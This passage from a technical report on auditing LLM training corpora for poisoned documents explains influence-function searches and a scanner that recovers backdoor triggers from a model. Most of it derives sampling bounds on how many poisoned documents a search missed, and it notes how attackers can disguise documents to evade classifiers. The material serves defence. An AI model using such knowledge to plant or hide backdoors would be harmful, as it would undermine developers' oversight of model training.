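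Another problem with the benchmark is that Li, Zhao and colleagues assume the harmful examples are the influential ones. They are influential as a group, since the model stayed safe without them. But if the model can learn the same behaviour from 19 other examples, removing one may change little, and a low score for it would be correct. Rewarding methods for finding the harmful examples also favours those that look for similar text. In Li, Le and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter experiment, a judge rated the documents found by representation similarity as more relevant than those found by LoGRA, but training on them had only about a quarter of the effect.

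In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) designed a test that avoids this assumption. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any sentence that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact. They kept the cases where only the first model had learned the property, and checked whether influence functions identified the removed sentences. On average, the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always have the property. The models were small, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that, for models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

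This evidence supports using influence as an additional filter, especially for documents that look harmless, but not as the only one. An ordinary embedding or classifier may well do better on openly harmful text.

### Why recall is hard to define

An auditor would need the true list of influential documents to calculate the recall of an influence search. Li, Le and colleagues measured the effect of removing each of 50 documents from a set of 1,024. Chance differences between training runs can hide the effect of one document, so they repeated the measurements with 50 random seeds and trained 2,550 models in all. LoRIF's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects. Measuring each of a billion documents this way would take about 50 billion training runs.

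Even that list would not answer the auditor's question, because influence is not additive. Suppose a backdoor works if the corpus contains at least 250 poisoned documents, and an attacker has planted 1,000. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero, although removing all of them would eliminate the backdoor. If the attacker has planted exactly 250, removing any one disables the backdoor, so each document's influence equals the entire effect. The scores therefore add up to zero in the first case and 250 times the real effect in the second. An influence function may still give all 1,000 documents high scores, because their gradients point in the same direction as the query's. Those scores would help the auditor, even though they would all be false positives by the definition of influence.

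The auditor also has to choose how much influence makes a document relevant. Nearly every document has some effect, and the removal experiment showed no natural cutoff. The number of relevant documents, and therefore the recall, depends on an arbitrary cutoff and on the particular model and training run.

A more workable target is a set of documents whose combined effect has been tested. A developer who plants poisoned documents in small training runs to look for a threshold can also count how many of them an influence search finds. This measures recall, but only for documents of that type.

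Finally, the search needs a query, so the auditor must already know which behaviour to trace. Reddy and colleagues could trace misalignment to insecure code because they had the misaligned answers. For a backdoor, the auditor would normally need the trigger as well as the response. The persona features of Vetter and colleagues offer a different starting point, but finding them still required a model known to be misaligned, to compare with a well-behaved one.

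### Starting from the model when the behaviour is unknown

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, look for backdoors without the corpus, the trigger or an example of the bad behaviour. They rely on the fact that models tend to memorise poisoned examples. Their scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for generating text. A poisoned model often reproduces its poisoned training examples.
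2. It collects the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model pays little attention to the candidate while processing the question, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the usual answer.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

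The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed phrase after a trigger, and five of six trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. In the models it missed, the trigger either did not emerge as a recurring string or did not rank in the top ten.

An auditor who has recovered a trigger can search the corpus for that exact string and use the triggered response as the query for an influence search. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, so the recovered string may be incomplete, and the auditor should also search for fragments of it.

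If the scanner finds nothing, however, the auditor can't bound the number of poisoned documents. Bullwinkel and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and tested only fixed triggers that models had learned in fine-tuning. A model may memorize a backdoor much more weakly when it learns it in pretraining, from 250 documents scattered among billions. The last step also requires some idea of what to measure. The researchers used one score for fixed phrases and another for insecure code, and both could miss a backdoor with a different effect.

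## Sampling the documents the search left behind

However auditors combine text search, embeddings and influence scores, they need to label a random sample of the excluded documents to bound the number the search missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari derive exact bounds for such samples and prove that no other kind of audit can work with far fewer labels. The calculations here, like theirs, assume that the labeller makes no mistakes.

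### Why labels from the flagged set can't bound the misses

It is tempting to judge a search by what it found. If labellers have read all 10 million flagged documents, and the relevant ones became very rare towards the cutoff, it seems that few can remain below it. But Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labels from the flagged set alone can't support any useful bound. Their proof compares two possible sets of true labels for the same corpus:

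1. In case A, no excluded document is relevant.
2. In case B, every excluded document is relevant. The flagged documents have the same labels as in case A.
3. An auditor who labels only flagged documents sees the same thing in both cases, so the procedure reports the same bound in both. (If it involves chance, it reports each possible bound with the same probability.)
4. A valid 95% procedure must give a true bound at least 95% of the time in case B, where the search missed the whole pool.
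5. The procedure must therefore report a bound at least as large as the whole pool 95% of the time in case A too.

For the billion-document corpus, the auditor could say only that the search missed at most 990 million documents. Unlimited unlabelled text would not help, because it would also be the same in both cases.

Without sampling the excluded web pages, an auditor can't rule out even the implausible case that all of them are harmful unless they make an assumption, such as that documents with low classifier scores are rarely relevant. That is plausible for ordinary documents but not for disguised ones, which an attacker has written to get low scores. Webber makes a similar point about estimating the total number of relevant documents from the overlap between two searches, a method that in its simplest form requires the searches to be independent. Stronger assumptions give tighter bounds,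 but the auditor can rely on those bounds only if the assumptions are true.

### What a sample with no finds proves

Even one label from the pool helps a little. If the auditor draws a document at random and it is harmless, the 95% bound falls from the whole pool to 95% of it. The general formula takes three steps:

- If a share *p* of the pool is relevant, a random document is harmless with probability 1 − *p*.
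- A sample of *n* documents contains nothing relevant with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.
- The auditor rules out every *p* for which this probability is below δ, the permitted chance of a false bound.

The largest *p* that survives is the one for which (1 − *p*)^*n* equals δ, so

largest elusion rate = 1 − δ^(1/*n*)

With δ = 5% and a sample of 300 documents, none of them relevant, the upper bound on the elusion rate is 0.99%. The bound is wrong only if the true rate is higher and the sample still contains nothing relevant, which happens less than 5% of the time.

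When *p* is small, the largest elusion rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a certain complication may still have a true rate as high as 1%.

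Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, state the rule differently for election auditors. The sample should be large enough to contain three bad items on average if the problem is as large as the auditor fears. A sample that large will then almost always contain at least one bad item.

The size of the pool does not appear in the rule. Aslam and colleagues compare it to looking for black grains in well-mixed sand: a handful is enough, whether the sand fills a cup or covers a beach. This is true when the target is a rate. But a developer worried about backdoors has a target count, and the same rate means more documents in a larger pool. For a count, the rule becomes

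largest missed count ≈ 3 / share of the pool sampled

An auditor who samples 1% of a pool and finds no misses can rule out more than about 300 misses in the pool, whether it has 70,000 documents or 990 million.

### Exact bounds for a finite pool

The formula 1 − δ^(1/*n*) assumes that the auditor could draw the same document twice. In practice, auditors set aside each document they draw, which makes a sample slightly more informative. Suppose a pool of ten documents contains two relevant ones, and the auditor draws three. The chance of finding neither is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or 47%. If repeats were allowed, it would be 0.8^3, or 51%.

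For a pool of *N*₀ documents, *M* of them relevant, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is

(*N*₀ − *M*)/*N*₀ × (*N*₀ − *M* − 1)/(*N*₀ − 1) × … (*n* factors in all)

This is one case of the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of finds when sampling without replacement. The largest missed count is the largest *M* for which the chance of no finds is at least δ.

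Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work through a corpus of 100,000 sentences. A search flags 30,000 and excludes 70,000, and the auditor labels 300 of the excluded sentences without finding a relevant one. They set δ to 2.5% because they need the other 2.5% for a second bound. A sample of 300 would miss every relevant sentence just over 2.5% of the time if 853 remained, and just under 2.5% of the time if 854 remained, so the auditor reports at most 853 misses. The simpler formula gives 855. When the sample contains no relevant sentences, any error in that formula makes the limit too high, never too low. With the full 5% available, the limit would be about 694.

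When the sample does contain relevant items, the auditor rules out a missed count if it would produce *that many finds or fewer* with probability below δ. Each find raises the limit considerably:

| Relevant sentences among the 300 | Plain estimate of misses | Largest missed count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 853 |
| 1 | 233 | 1,287 |
| 2 | 467 | 1,668 |

If the target was to miss less than 1% of the corpus, or 1,000 sentences, a single find is enough to fail the audit.

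An auditor who starts from a target and wants to know how many items to sample can use a formula by Aslam and colleagues. To show with confidence *c* that fewer than *b* of *n* objects are bad, the sample needs about

(*n* − (*b* − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*b*))

objects, rounded up. They proved that the result is never too small, and in tests on up to 10,000 objects, with confidence up to 99%, it was never more than one too large. One of their examples is a county with 400 precincts where the winner leads by 1% of the vote. If a cheat would not dare to change more than 20% of the votes in any precinct, reversing the result takes at least 10 precincts. The formula then requires a recount in 103 of the 400, while the rule of three gives 120.

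### Sampling both sides to bound recall

A recall bound also depends on how many relevant items the search found. If the flagged set is too large to read in full, the auditor can sample it as well, which Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call a two-pool design.

In their example, the auditor labels 500 of the 30,000 flagged sentences and 100 are relevant. The plain estimate is that the flagged set contains 6,000 relevant sentences, but chance may have made the sample look too good. The auditor therefore takes the smallest number that would give 100 or more finds at least 2.5% of the time, which is 4,983. Recall rises with the number found and falls with the number missed, so the lowest value it can have is

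4,983 / (4,983 + 853) = 85.3%

Each of the two bounds is false at most 2.5% of the time, so the chance that either is false is at most 5%, and the recall bound has 95% confidence. The auditor may divide the 5% unevenly but must do so before seeing the labels.

Finding one relevant sentence among the 300 excluded sentences would lower the recall bound to 79.4%, and finding two would lower it to 74.9%. Reading the whole flagged set would raise the bound. If that reading confirmed 6,000 relevant sentences, the auditor could assign the full 5% chance of error to the excluded pool and certify a recall of 89.6%.

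An auditor could also draw a single sample from the whole corpus, but would then label some flagged sentences, where there are no misses to find. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that matching the limit of 853 this way would take 431 labels instead of 300. The saving from sampling only the excluded pool depends on how much of the corpus the search flagged. In the billion-document audit, the search flagged 1%, so the saving is also about 1%.

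### What the billion-document audit requires

In that audit, the excluded pool contains 990 million documents, and the developer wants to show that fewer than 250 of them are relevant. If the developer samples 3,000 documents and none is relevant, the elusion rate is at most 0.0998% with 95% confidence, so the search could still have missed up to about 988,000 relevant documents. If the search found 750 relevant documents, the certified recall is less than 0.1%.

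The number of labels needed follows from the chance that a sample misses *m* relevant documents. That chance is at most (1 − *n*/*N*₀)^*m*, so a zero-find sample proves that fewer than *m* remain if

*n* ≥ *N*₀ × (1 − δ^(1/*m*))

For 990 million documents and 95% confidence, this gives the following sample sizes, provided that the sample contains nothing relevant.

| Largest missed count to certify | Documents to label | Share of the pool |
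|---|---|---|
| 988,000 | 3,000 | 0.0003% |
| 9,900 | 300,000 | 0.03% |
| 249 | 11.8 million | 1.2% |
| 100 | 29 million | 2.9% |
| 22 | 121 million | 12% |
| 0 | 940.5 million | 95% |

At one minute each, labelling 11.8 million documents would take about 100 years of full-time work. A language model could label them much faster, but the bound would then also depend on how many relevant documents the model fails to recognise. The more cautious limits of 100 and 22 come from the poisoning experiments. The last row (*m* = 1) corresponds to a limit of zero, which is not achievable in practice.

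These sample sizes also assume that the auditor finds no relevant documents, which is unlikely unless the pool is much cleaner than the target requires. Suppose only 50 relevant documents remain, a fifth of the limit. A sample of 11.8 million will contain at least one of them 45% of the time. Finding one raises the upper bound on missed documents from 249 to about 396, so the developer can't certify fewer than 250 misses even though there are only 50. To allow for one relevant document in the sample and still certify fewer than 250 misses, the auditor has to label about 18.6 million documents.

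### Why a cleverer audit can't avoid the cost

A simple random sample looks like a crude tool. An auditor might hope to do better by starting with the most suspicious documents and letting each label decide which document to read next. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that this can't help much. They consider any audit that meets two conditions:

- If *m* or more relevant documents remain, the auditor wrongly certifies "fewer than *m*" with probability at most δ.
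- If none remain, the auditor succeeds in certifying "fewer than *m*" with probability at least 1 − β.

The second condition excludes audits that are valid only because they never certify anything. Every audit that meets both must, when the pool is clean, label on average at least

(1 − β − δ) × *N*₀/*m*

excluded documents. The auditor may choose documents in any order, stop at any time and read the entire flagged set for free.

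The proof imagines planting relevant documents in a clean pool:

1. Run the audit on a pool with no relevant documents. The auditor labels some number *T* of them, all harmless, and certifies "fewer than *m*" with probability at least 1 − β.
2. Choose *m* documents in the pool at random and suppose that they had been relevant all along.
3. Each labelled document is one of the *m* with probability *m*/*N*₀, so the chance that the auditor labelled any of them is at most *mT*/*N*₀.
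4. If the auditor labelled none of them, every label is the same as before. The auditor therefore takes the same steps and issues the same certificate, which is now false.
5. The probability of a false certificate is therefore at least 1 − β minus the average of *mT*/*N*₀. It may not exceed δ, which gives the formula.

Loh and Lee use the same idea to prove that no index can safely skip most of a corpus. Adapting to the labels doesn't help because every document in a clean pool gets the same label, "not relevant". Starting with suspicious documents doesn't help either, because the certificate has to be valid wherever the relevant documents are, including among the least suspicious.

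An auditor who wants to certify fewer than 250 misses, and to succeed 95% of the time when the pool is clean, needs at least 0.9 × 990 million / 250, or about 3.6 million labels. The simple sample takes 11.8 million, about 3.3 times as many. A better design may need fewer than 11.8 million, but no design can meet these requirements with only a few thousand. The theorem covers only the clean pool, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari don't claim that simple sampling is the best design when some relevant documents remain. A large reduction in labels requires a smaller pool, a higher tolerable number of misses, or an assumption about where the misses are.

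### Freezing the search before opening the sample

All of these bounds require the auditor to finish the search before anyone sees the sample's labels. Suppose the pool of 70,000 sentences contains 2,000 relevant ones. A sample of 300 will contain about nine. The auditor picks a phrase from each of the nine and adds these phrases to the search. The new search flags all nine, leaving 291 sampled sentences, none of them relevant. If the auditor treats these 291 as a zero-find sample, the formula gives a limit of about 880 misses. But if the phrases catch few other sentences, almost 2,000 relevant ones are still in the pool.

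The formula assumes that a sample is unlikely to contain no relevant items when many remain in the pool. This assumption fails after the repair. The auditor built the new search to catch exactly the relevant items in the sample, so the sample will now contain none, however many the pool has. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require the auditor to settle both the search and the audit rules before seeing any of the sample's labels. The rules can still be adaptive if the auditor has written them down and someone has shown that the bound is valid under them. Until the search is settled, the auditor may tune it in any way using other labels.

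The auditor can freeze more than one version of the search. In another of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's examples, the auditor has three versions, each adding filters to the one before, and wants the smallest flagged set that misses at most 1% of the corpus. The auditor labels 300 excluded sentences for each version and finds none relevant. All three bounds must hold together, so each gets a third of the 5%.

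| Share of corpus flagged | Largest share of corpus missed |
|---|---|
| 15% | 1.16% |
| 30% | 0.95% |
| 38% | 0.84% |

All three bounds hold at once with 95% confidence, so the auditor can look at the labels first and then choose the version that flags 30%. The number of labels needed per version grows slowly as the error is divided among more versions. Showing that the elusion rate is at most 1% takes 299 labels for one version, and 528 each for ten versions.

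If the auditor has also fixed the 1% target in advance, each test can use the full 5% error instead of a share of it. The auditor tests the version with the largest flagged set first, then the next largest, stops at the first failure and keeps the last version that passed. The auditor can end up with a bad version only if the first bad one in this order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. With the same zero finds, the version that flags 15% now has a limit of 0.85 × 0.99%, or 0.84%, and passes. The review is then half as large as before. But the auditor learns only that this version meets the 1% target and can't use the results for a stricter target chosen later.

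### What a failed audit permits

Aslam and colleagues stress that a sampling audit is one-sided. A sample with no bad items rules out a large problem, but finding a bad item only means that the auditor can't rule one out. Finding a relevant document in the sample therefore does not show that the pool contains too many. In an election audit, finding a bad item normally leads to a wider investigation.

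After a failed audit, the auditor can still report a weaker bound, such as at most 396 misses instead of 249, because the exact formula is valid for any number of finds. The auditor can also study the sampled documents to improve the search, but their labels then become design data, and the improved search needs a new sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that even knowing only that a version failed gives information about where the misses are.

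A new sample gives a valid bound for that round, but a developer who keeps repairing and retesting until an audit passes has several chances to pass by luck. If ten versions in a row each miss slightly too many documents, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. To prevent this, the auditor can divide the 5% error allowance among the rounds in advance, for example by allowing 2.5% for the first round and halving the allowance for each later round, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first round then needs about 23% more labels than an audit that uses the full 5%, and the second about 46% more.

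Extending a disappointing sample causes a similar problem. Suppose the auditor labels 11.8 million documents, finds one that is relevant, and extends the sample to 18.6 million in the hope of finding no more. If 250 relevant documents remain, a test that requires no relevant documents in 11.8 million has about a 5% chance of passing, as does a test that allows one in 18.6 million. But an auditor who can pass at either stage has about a 7.6% chance.

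An auditor who wants to look at the results while still sampling can use the bounds in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020). The auditor can recalculate these bounds after every draw, with a limited chance that any of them is ever false. They are somewhat wider than a bound calculated for one fixed sample size, and the auditor has to choose the method before labeling the first document.

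### Why approximate intervals fail for rare items

Most statistical software offers a simpler interval based on the normal distribution, or bell curve. For a sample of *n* documents of which a share *p* is relevant, the 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

When the sample contains no relevant documents, *p* is 0 and the interval has zero width, so the auditor would report an elusion rate of 0 and a recall of 100%, with no uncertainty. If the pool of 990 million contains 250 relevant documents, a sample of 3,000 will contain none of them more than 99.9% of the time, so the nominal 95% interval would almost always miss the true elusion rate.

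A sample that contains no rare items can also make an automatic procedure stop too soon. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) examines a rule that takes at least 30 draws and stops once the normal interval is narrow enough. An event with a probability of one in 1,000 has a 97% chance of not appearing in the first 30 draws. The interval then has zero width, so the procedure stops after those 30 draws.

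The normal interval can contain the true value less often than it should, even when the event is not rare. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of language models whose true accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%. With 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

Webber tested nine kinds of confidence interval for recall on simulated legal searches in which between 0.3% and 11.5% of the documents were relevant. Nominal 95% intervals from the standard normal method contained the true recall 86% of the time. A common correction, adding two imaginary relevant and two imaginary irrelevant documents to each sample, lowered this to 83%. For one real search in a public evaluation of legal search systems, the normal method gave an upper limit of 107% recall, even though the search had missed several documents known to be relevant.

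Plain estimates of recall are also too high on average. In Webber's example of a search with a true recall of 25%, the estimates from repeated samples average 31%.

Webber recommends a Bayesian method instead. It starts from a weak assumption about how many relevant documents are in the flagged set and in the excluded pool, updates both with the samples, and simulates the range of plausible recall values. On average over many searches, these intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time, but they can do worse in particular cases, including when the relevant items are very rare. If a sample of 3,000 documents from the pool of 990 million contains only harmless ones, the same weak assumption gives an upper limit of about 634,000 misses, well below the exact limit of 988,000. If the true number were 640,000, a sample of 3,000 would contain none of them about 14% of the time, and the "95%"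 limit would then be too low. Webber acknowledges that anyone who needs a guaranteed minimum should use an exact method.

Some simple bounds are valid but need far too many labels. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the error of an estimated share but doesn't use the fact that the share is small. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* calculates that estimating any probability to within one percentage point this way takes 18,445 draws, whereas a sample of 299 documents, all harmless, is enough to show that an elusion rate is at most 1%. Using Hoeffding's inequality to show that a pool of 990 million documents contains fewer than 250 misses would take about 23 trillion draws.

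Exact intervals are often criticized as too wide, and Bowyer and colleagues advise against them for that reason. The criticism applies mainly to two-sided intervals. Webber calculates that for a sample of 20, exact 95% intervals contain the true share 97.7% of the time on average. The upper bound for a sample with zero finds can't be tightened, because any smaller upper bound would be wrong more than 5% of the time for some elusion rates just above it.

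## Ways to need fewer labels

A simple random sample needs 11.8 million labels to certify that a pool of 990 million documents has fewer than 250 misses. The *N*₀/*m* lower bound shows that no audit can use far fewer labels without assuming something about where the misses are. Estimating recall directly takes even more labels. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, calculate that estimating recall to within five percentage points requires a random sample containing about 385 relevant documents. That takes 38,500 labels if 1% of documents are relevant, and 385 million if only 1,000 in a billion are.

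Any large reduction in labeling therefore has to rely on an assumption. An auditor can sample suspicious documents more heavily, label only the documents that several searches rank highly, estimate how many documents were missed from the overlap between searches, or plant known documents and count how many the search finds. Each method assumes something different, and an attacker can exploit most of these assumptions.

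### Sampling suspicious documents more heavily

A classifier's scores can divide the excluded pool into strata, or groups, and the auditor can label a larger share of the groups that seem likelier to contain misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a bound for such a sample:

largest elusion rate = sum over strata of (stratum's share of the pool × largest elusion rate in that stratum)

The bounds for the separate strata must all hold together, so they share the 5% chance of error.

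Suppose the 10 million excluded documents with the highest scores form one stratum and the other 980 million form another. The auditor uses almost half of the 11.8 million labels on the high-scoring stratum, allows each bound an error of 2.5%, and finds nothing relevant.

| Stratum | Documents | Labels | Share sampled | Largest missed count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 10 million | 5 million | 50% | 5 |
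| Low scores | 980 million | 6.8 million | 0.69% | 529 |
| Whole pool | 990 million | 11.8 million | 1.2% | 534 |

The same labels spread evenly over the pool would have given a limit of 249. Part of the loss comes from splitting the 5% between the two strata, but a single test of both still gives 430. The rest of the loss arises because the auditor concentrated the labels on high-scoring documents and learned too little about the others.

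This always happens, because all *m* misses could be in a single stratum. By the rule of three, the auditor has to sample about 3/*m* of that stratum to rule this out, or 1.2% when *m* is 250. The misses could be in any stratum with at least *m* documents, so the auditor has to sample every such stratum at that rate, the same rate as in the simple random sample. A cleverer design can't sample much less than 1/*m* of any of these strata, because the lower-bound proof also applies to each stratum separately.

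The auditor needs far fewer labels if they assume a limit on how many misses have low scores. If every miss has a high score, a sample of 119,000 documents from the upper stratum is enough to certify fewer than 250 misses. If up to 100 misses may have low scores, the required sample rises to 198,000. Both figures are under 2% of 11.8 million, but neither sample protects against an attacker who has written documents that the classifier scores as harmless.

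One use of strata needs no such assumption. The auditor can decide in advance to read the whole upper stratum, which takes 10 million more labels and in effect makes the flagged set larger. If 50 relevant documents remain and 40 of them have high scores, only 10 are then left in the pool. A 1.2% sample of the rest has an 11% chance of containing at least one of these and failing the audit, compared with 45% before.

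Instead of a bound, an auditor may want an estimate. When some documents were likelier than others to enter the sample, each relevant one has to count for more the less likely it was to be drawn:

estimated missed count = sum over the relevant documents in the sample of 1 / (chance of drawing that document)

Statisticians call this inverse-probability or Horvitz–Thompson estimation. At the rates in the table, a relevant document with a high score counts as 2 and one with a low score as 144. The estimate is right on average if every document had some chance of selection, but a single estimate can be far off. If the pool contains 100 misses, all with low scores, half of samples contain none of them and give an estimate of zero. Most of the others give 144 or 288.

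### Sampling in proportion to possible harm

Financial auditors use a related method, sampling with probability proportional to size. To check whether a company has overstated what its customers owe, an auditor draws dollars at random and examines the invoices they belong to, so a $10,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be chosen as a $1,000 one. This works because an invoice can't be overstated by more than its recorded amount.

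For a corpus, the auditor would need a ceiling *u* on the harm that each document could do. If *U* is the sum of all the ceilings and *H* is the total harm in the pool, the bound follows in four steps:

- The auditor draws each document with probability *u*/*U*.
- The ceilings of the harmful documents add up to at least *H*, so each draw hits a harmful document with probability at least *H*/*U*.
- All of *n* draws miss with probability at most (1 − *H*/*U*)^*n*.
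- If none of the draws is harmful, *H* is at most about 3*U*/*n*, with 95% confidence.

Suppose 1% of the pool could do one unit of harm per document and the other 99% at most a thousandth of a unit. Then *U* is about 10.9 million, and 130,000 draws are enough to show that the total harm is below 250 units.

Nobody knows such a ceiling for a document's influence on a model. Influence scores are estimates, and even the best agreed only moderately with the results of retraining. A document's effect also depends on how many similar documents are in the corpus. If one kind of document can do more harm than its supposed ceiling, the bound fails, and an attacker has good reason to look for that kind. Aslam and colleagues' election audit relied on a similar ceiling on how many votes a cheat would dare to change in one precinct.

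The auditor does know each document's length, which limits how many poisoned tokens it can contain. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments contained about 420,000 tokens. If documents in the pool average 1,000 tokens, the auditor needs about 7.1 million draws to show that fewer than 420,000 poisoned tokens remain. The saving is modest, but the bound also holds if an attacker puts the same amount of text into a few very long pages.

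### Letting a model predict the labels

A classifier that gives each document a probability of being relevant can also supply an estimate without any random sample. Yang and colleagues add up these probabilities:

estimated recall = sum over reviewed documents / sum over all documents

Using a classifier's probabilities to reduce labeling depends on a strong assumption, that the probabilities are well calibrated. For example, one in ten of the documents that the classifier scores at 10% should be relevant. In a pool of 990 million documents, an average probability of one in a million implies 990 misses, and an average of one in 10 million implies 99. Even to rule out the higher figure, the auditor would have to label about 3 million random documents and find none relevant.

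Prediction-powered inference removes the assumption by using a labelled random sample to correct the model:

estimated elusion rate = average prediction in the pool + average of (true label − prediction) in the sample

*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) explains that the predictions can come from an arbitrarily complex model and that the guarantees need only very weak assumptions. A poor model makes the correction large and highly variable, which widens the interval but keeps it valid. With a good model, the auditor needs fewer labels. For example, if 30% of documents are relevant and the model classifies 95% of all documents correctly, the differences between label and prediction vary much less than the labels do, so about a quarter as many labels give an equally precise estimate.

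That saving almost disappears in an excluded pool. The search has already flagged the documents its classifier recognised as relevant, so the classifier predicts "not relevant" for nearly every document left in the pool. If every prediction is zero, the formula reduces to the plain estimate, which is the share of relevant documents in the sample.

A different model doesn't solve the problem. Suppose it predicts that 1,000 documents in the pool are relevant, and the auditor labels 3,000 random documents and every label matches the model's prediction. The corrected estimate is 1,000 misses, with no visible error. But 3,000 matching labels can't rule out another 988,000 relevant documents that the model misclassified.

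*Prediction-Powered E-Values* extends the method to e-values, which measure the evidence against a hypothesis and average at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is true, an e-value of 20 or more occurs at most 5% of the time. With e-values, the auditor can retrain the model and change how to choose documents during labelling. This flexibility is convenient in a long audit, but it can't reduce the number of labels from millions to thousands, because the lower bound also applies to adaptive audits.

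### Labelling only what several searches rank highly

Researchers who test search engines have faced the same problem for decades, because measuring recall requires knowing every relevant document in a collection. *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (2023) explains that a random sample doesn't help because almost everything in it would be irrelevant.

In pooling, several systems search for the same topic, people label the top *k* results of each, and everything else counts as irrelevant. (The "pool" here is the set of documents that people label, the opposite of an excluded pool.) If five searches each contribute their top 100,000 documents, an auditor labels at most 500,000 out of a billion. The method relies on each relevant document ranking near the top of at least one search.

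Most of the evidence comes from TREC, an annual series of search experiments that began in 1992. In *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (1998), Zobel found that TREC's pools were good enough to compare systems with each other but overestimated recall, because many relevant documents had probably never been found; pooling could miss up to half. According to NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, checks for missed documents found additional relevant ones spread fairly evenly across systems but very unevenly across topics. An auditor could similarly find nearly all examples of one harm and few of another.

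A larger corpus makes pooling worse. In *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) studied a set of about a million news articles for which 50 searches had each contributed their top 55 results on each of 50 topics. One search used words from documents that people had judged relevant in an older collection, rather than starting from the words in a topic's title. Its overall performance was about average, but about 405 of the 2,750 documents it contributed were relevant documents that no other search contributed.

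The other searches had mostly returned documents that contained the title words. A typical title word appeared in 72% of the documents judged relevant, up from 59% in the older collection, which was half the size. The figure rose for 48 of the 50 topics. Buckley and colleagues conclude that as a collection grows, documents containing the title words fill the pool and crowd out other relevant documents. The usual way to check a pool is to remove the documents that only one group's searches found and measure how much the scores change. But if all the searches work in much the same way, they miss the same documents, and the check doesn't reveal the problem.

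Pooling can work well when the labelled set is large relative to the corpus. Buckley and colleagues searched for missed documents in a collection of 250,000 web pages, where people had labelled about 950 pages per topic. They found less than one new relevant page per topic on average. But if the same share were needed in a corpus of a billion documents, people would have to label 3.8 million documents per topic or type of harm. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) likewise concludes that pooling can't produce reliable collections of unlimited size without unlimited labelling budgets.

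In practice, labelling budgets have not kept up. Lu, Moffat and Culpepper (*The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics*) report that pools for the very large ClueWeb collections went only 20 results deep. Labelling in a better order helps somewhat. One method always takes the next document from the search that most recently produced a relevant one. Buckley and colleagues found that it recovered 79% of the known relevant documents with 48% of the "irrelevant" labels, which they considered too small a gain for very large collections. Soboroff (2007), in *A Comparison of Pooled and Sampled Relevance Judgments*, describes how TREC also tried labelling a deep random sample alongside the pool to measure what the pool had missed.

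*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) describes a partial fix for newer systems. Across four collections and six families of search models, the researchers treated documents that only one family had found as irrelevant, which put 19 pairs of systems in the wrong order. Labelling the new documents whenever a system joined the comparison removed all 19 errors. An auditor can do the same by labelling whatever each additional search finds, but a document that no search returns still counts as harmless.

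TREC's Total Recall track tested searches that aim to find every relevant document. *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) describes tests on 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida, with 34 topics. Each system submitted one document at a time, learned immediately whether it was relevant, and declared when it would stop. Systems derived from the organisers' own program had reached about 95% recall by their declared stopping point, and teams that searched partly by hand had reached about 75%.

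The organisers used interactive searching and machine learning to decide which emails to label. Any relevant email that none of these methods found would be missing from both the results and the total count of relevant emails, so it would not lower the measured recall. The assessors also sorted the relevant emails into 348 subtopics, and average recall was about as high for subtopics as for whole topics. This is evidence against large blind spots, but only among the kinds of email that somebody had already found.

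To test the labels and their completeness, the organisers drew a weighted sample of 50 emails per topic, had three more assessors judge each one, and recalculated recall with the inverse-probability formula. Recall was somewhat lower when they counted an email as relevant if most of the three said so. The best systems reached only about 70% when judged by any single new assessor. The drop includes the effects of disagreement between assessors and of any relevant emails the original labelling missed, which can't be separated using these figures. With 50 emails per topic, one relevant email that had a low chance of selection can also change the estimate a lot.

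### Estimating misses from overlap

Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace capture-recapture to Petersen, who estimated the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord in 1896. A biologist marks and releases one catch of fish, then estimates the population from the share of a second catch that is marked. Two searches of a corpus can take the place of the two catches.

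Suppose search A finds 100 relevant documents, search B finds 80, and 60 are in both sets.

- A found 60 of B's 80 documents, or 75%.
- If A also found 75% of all relevant documents, there are 100 / 0.75 = 133 of them.
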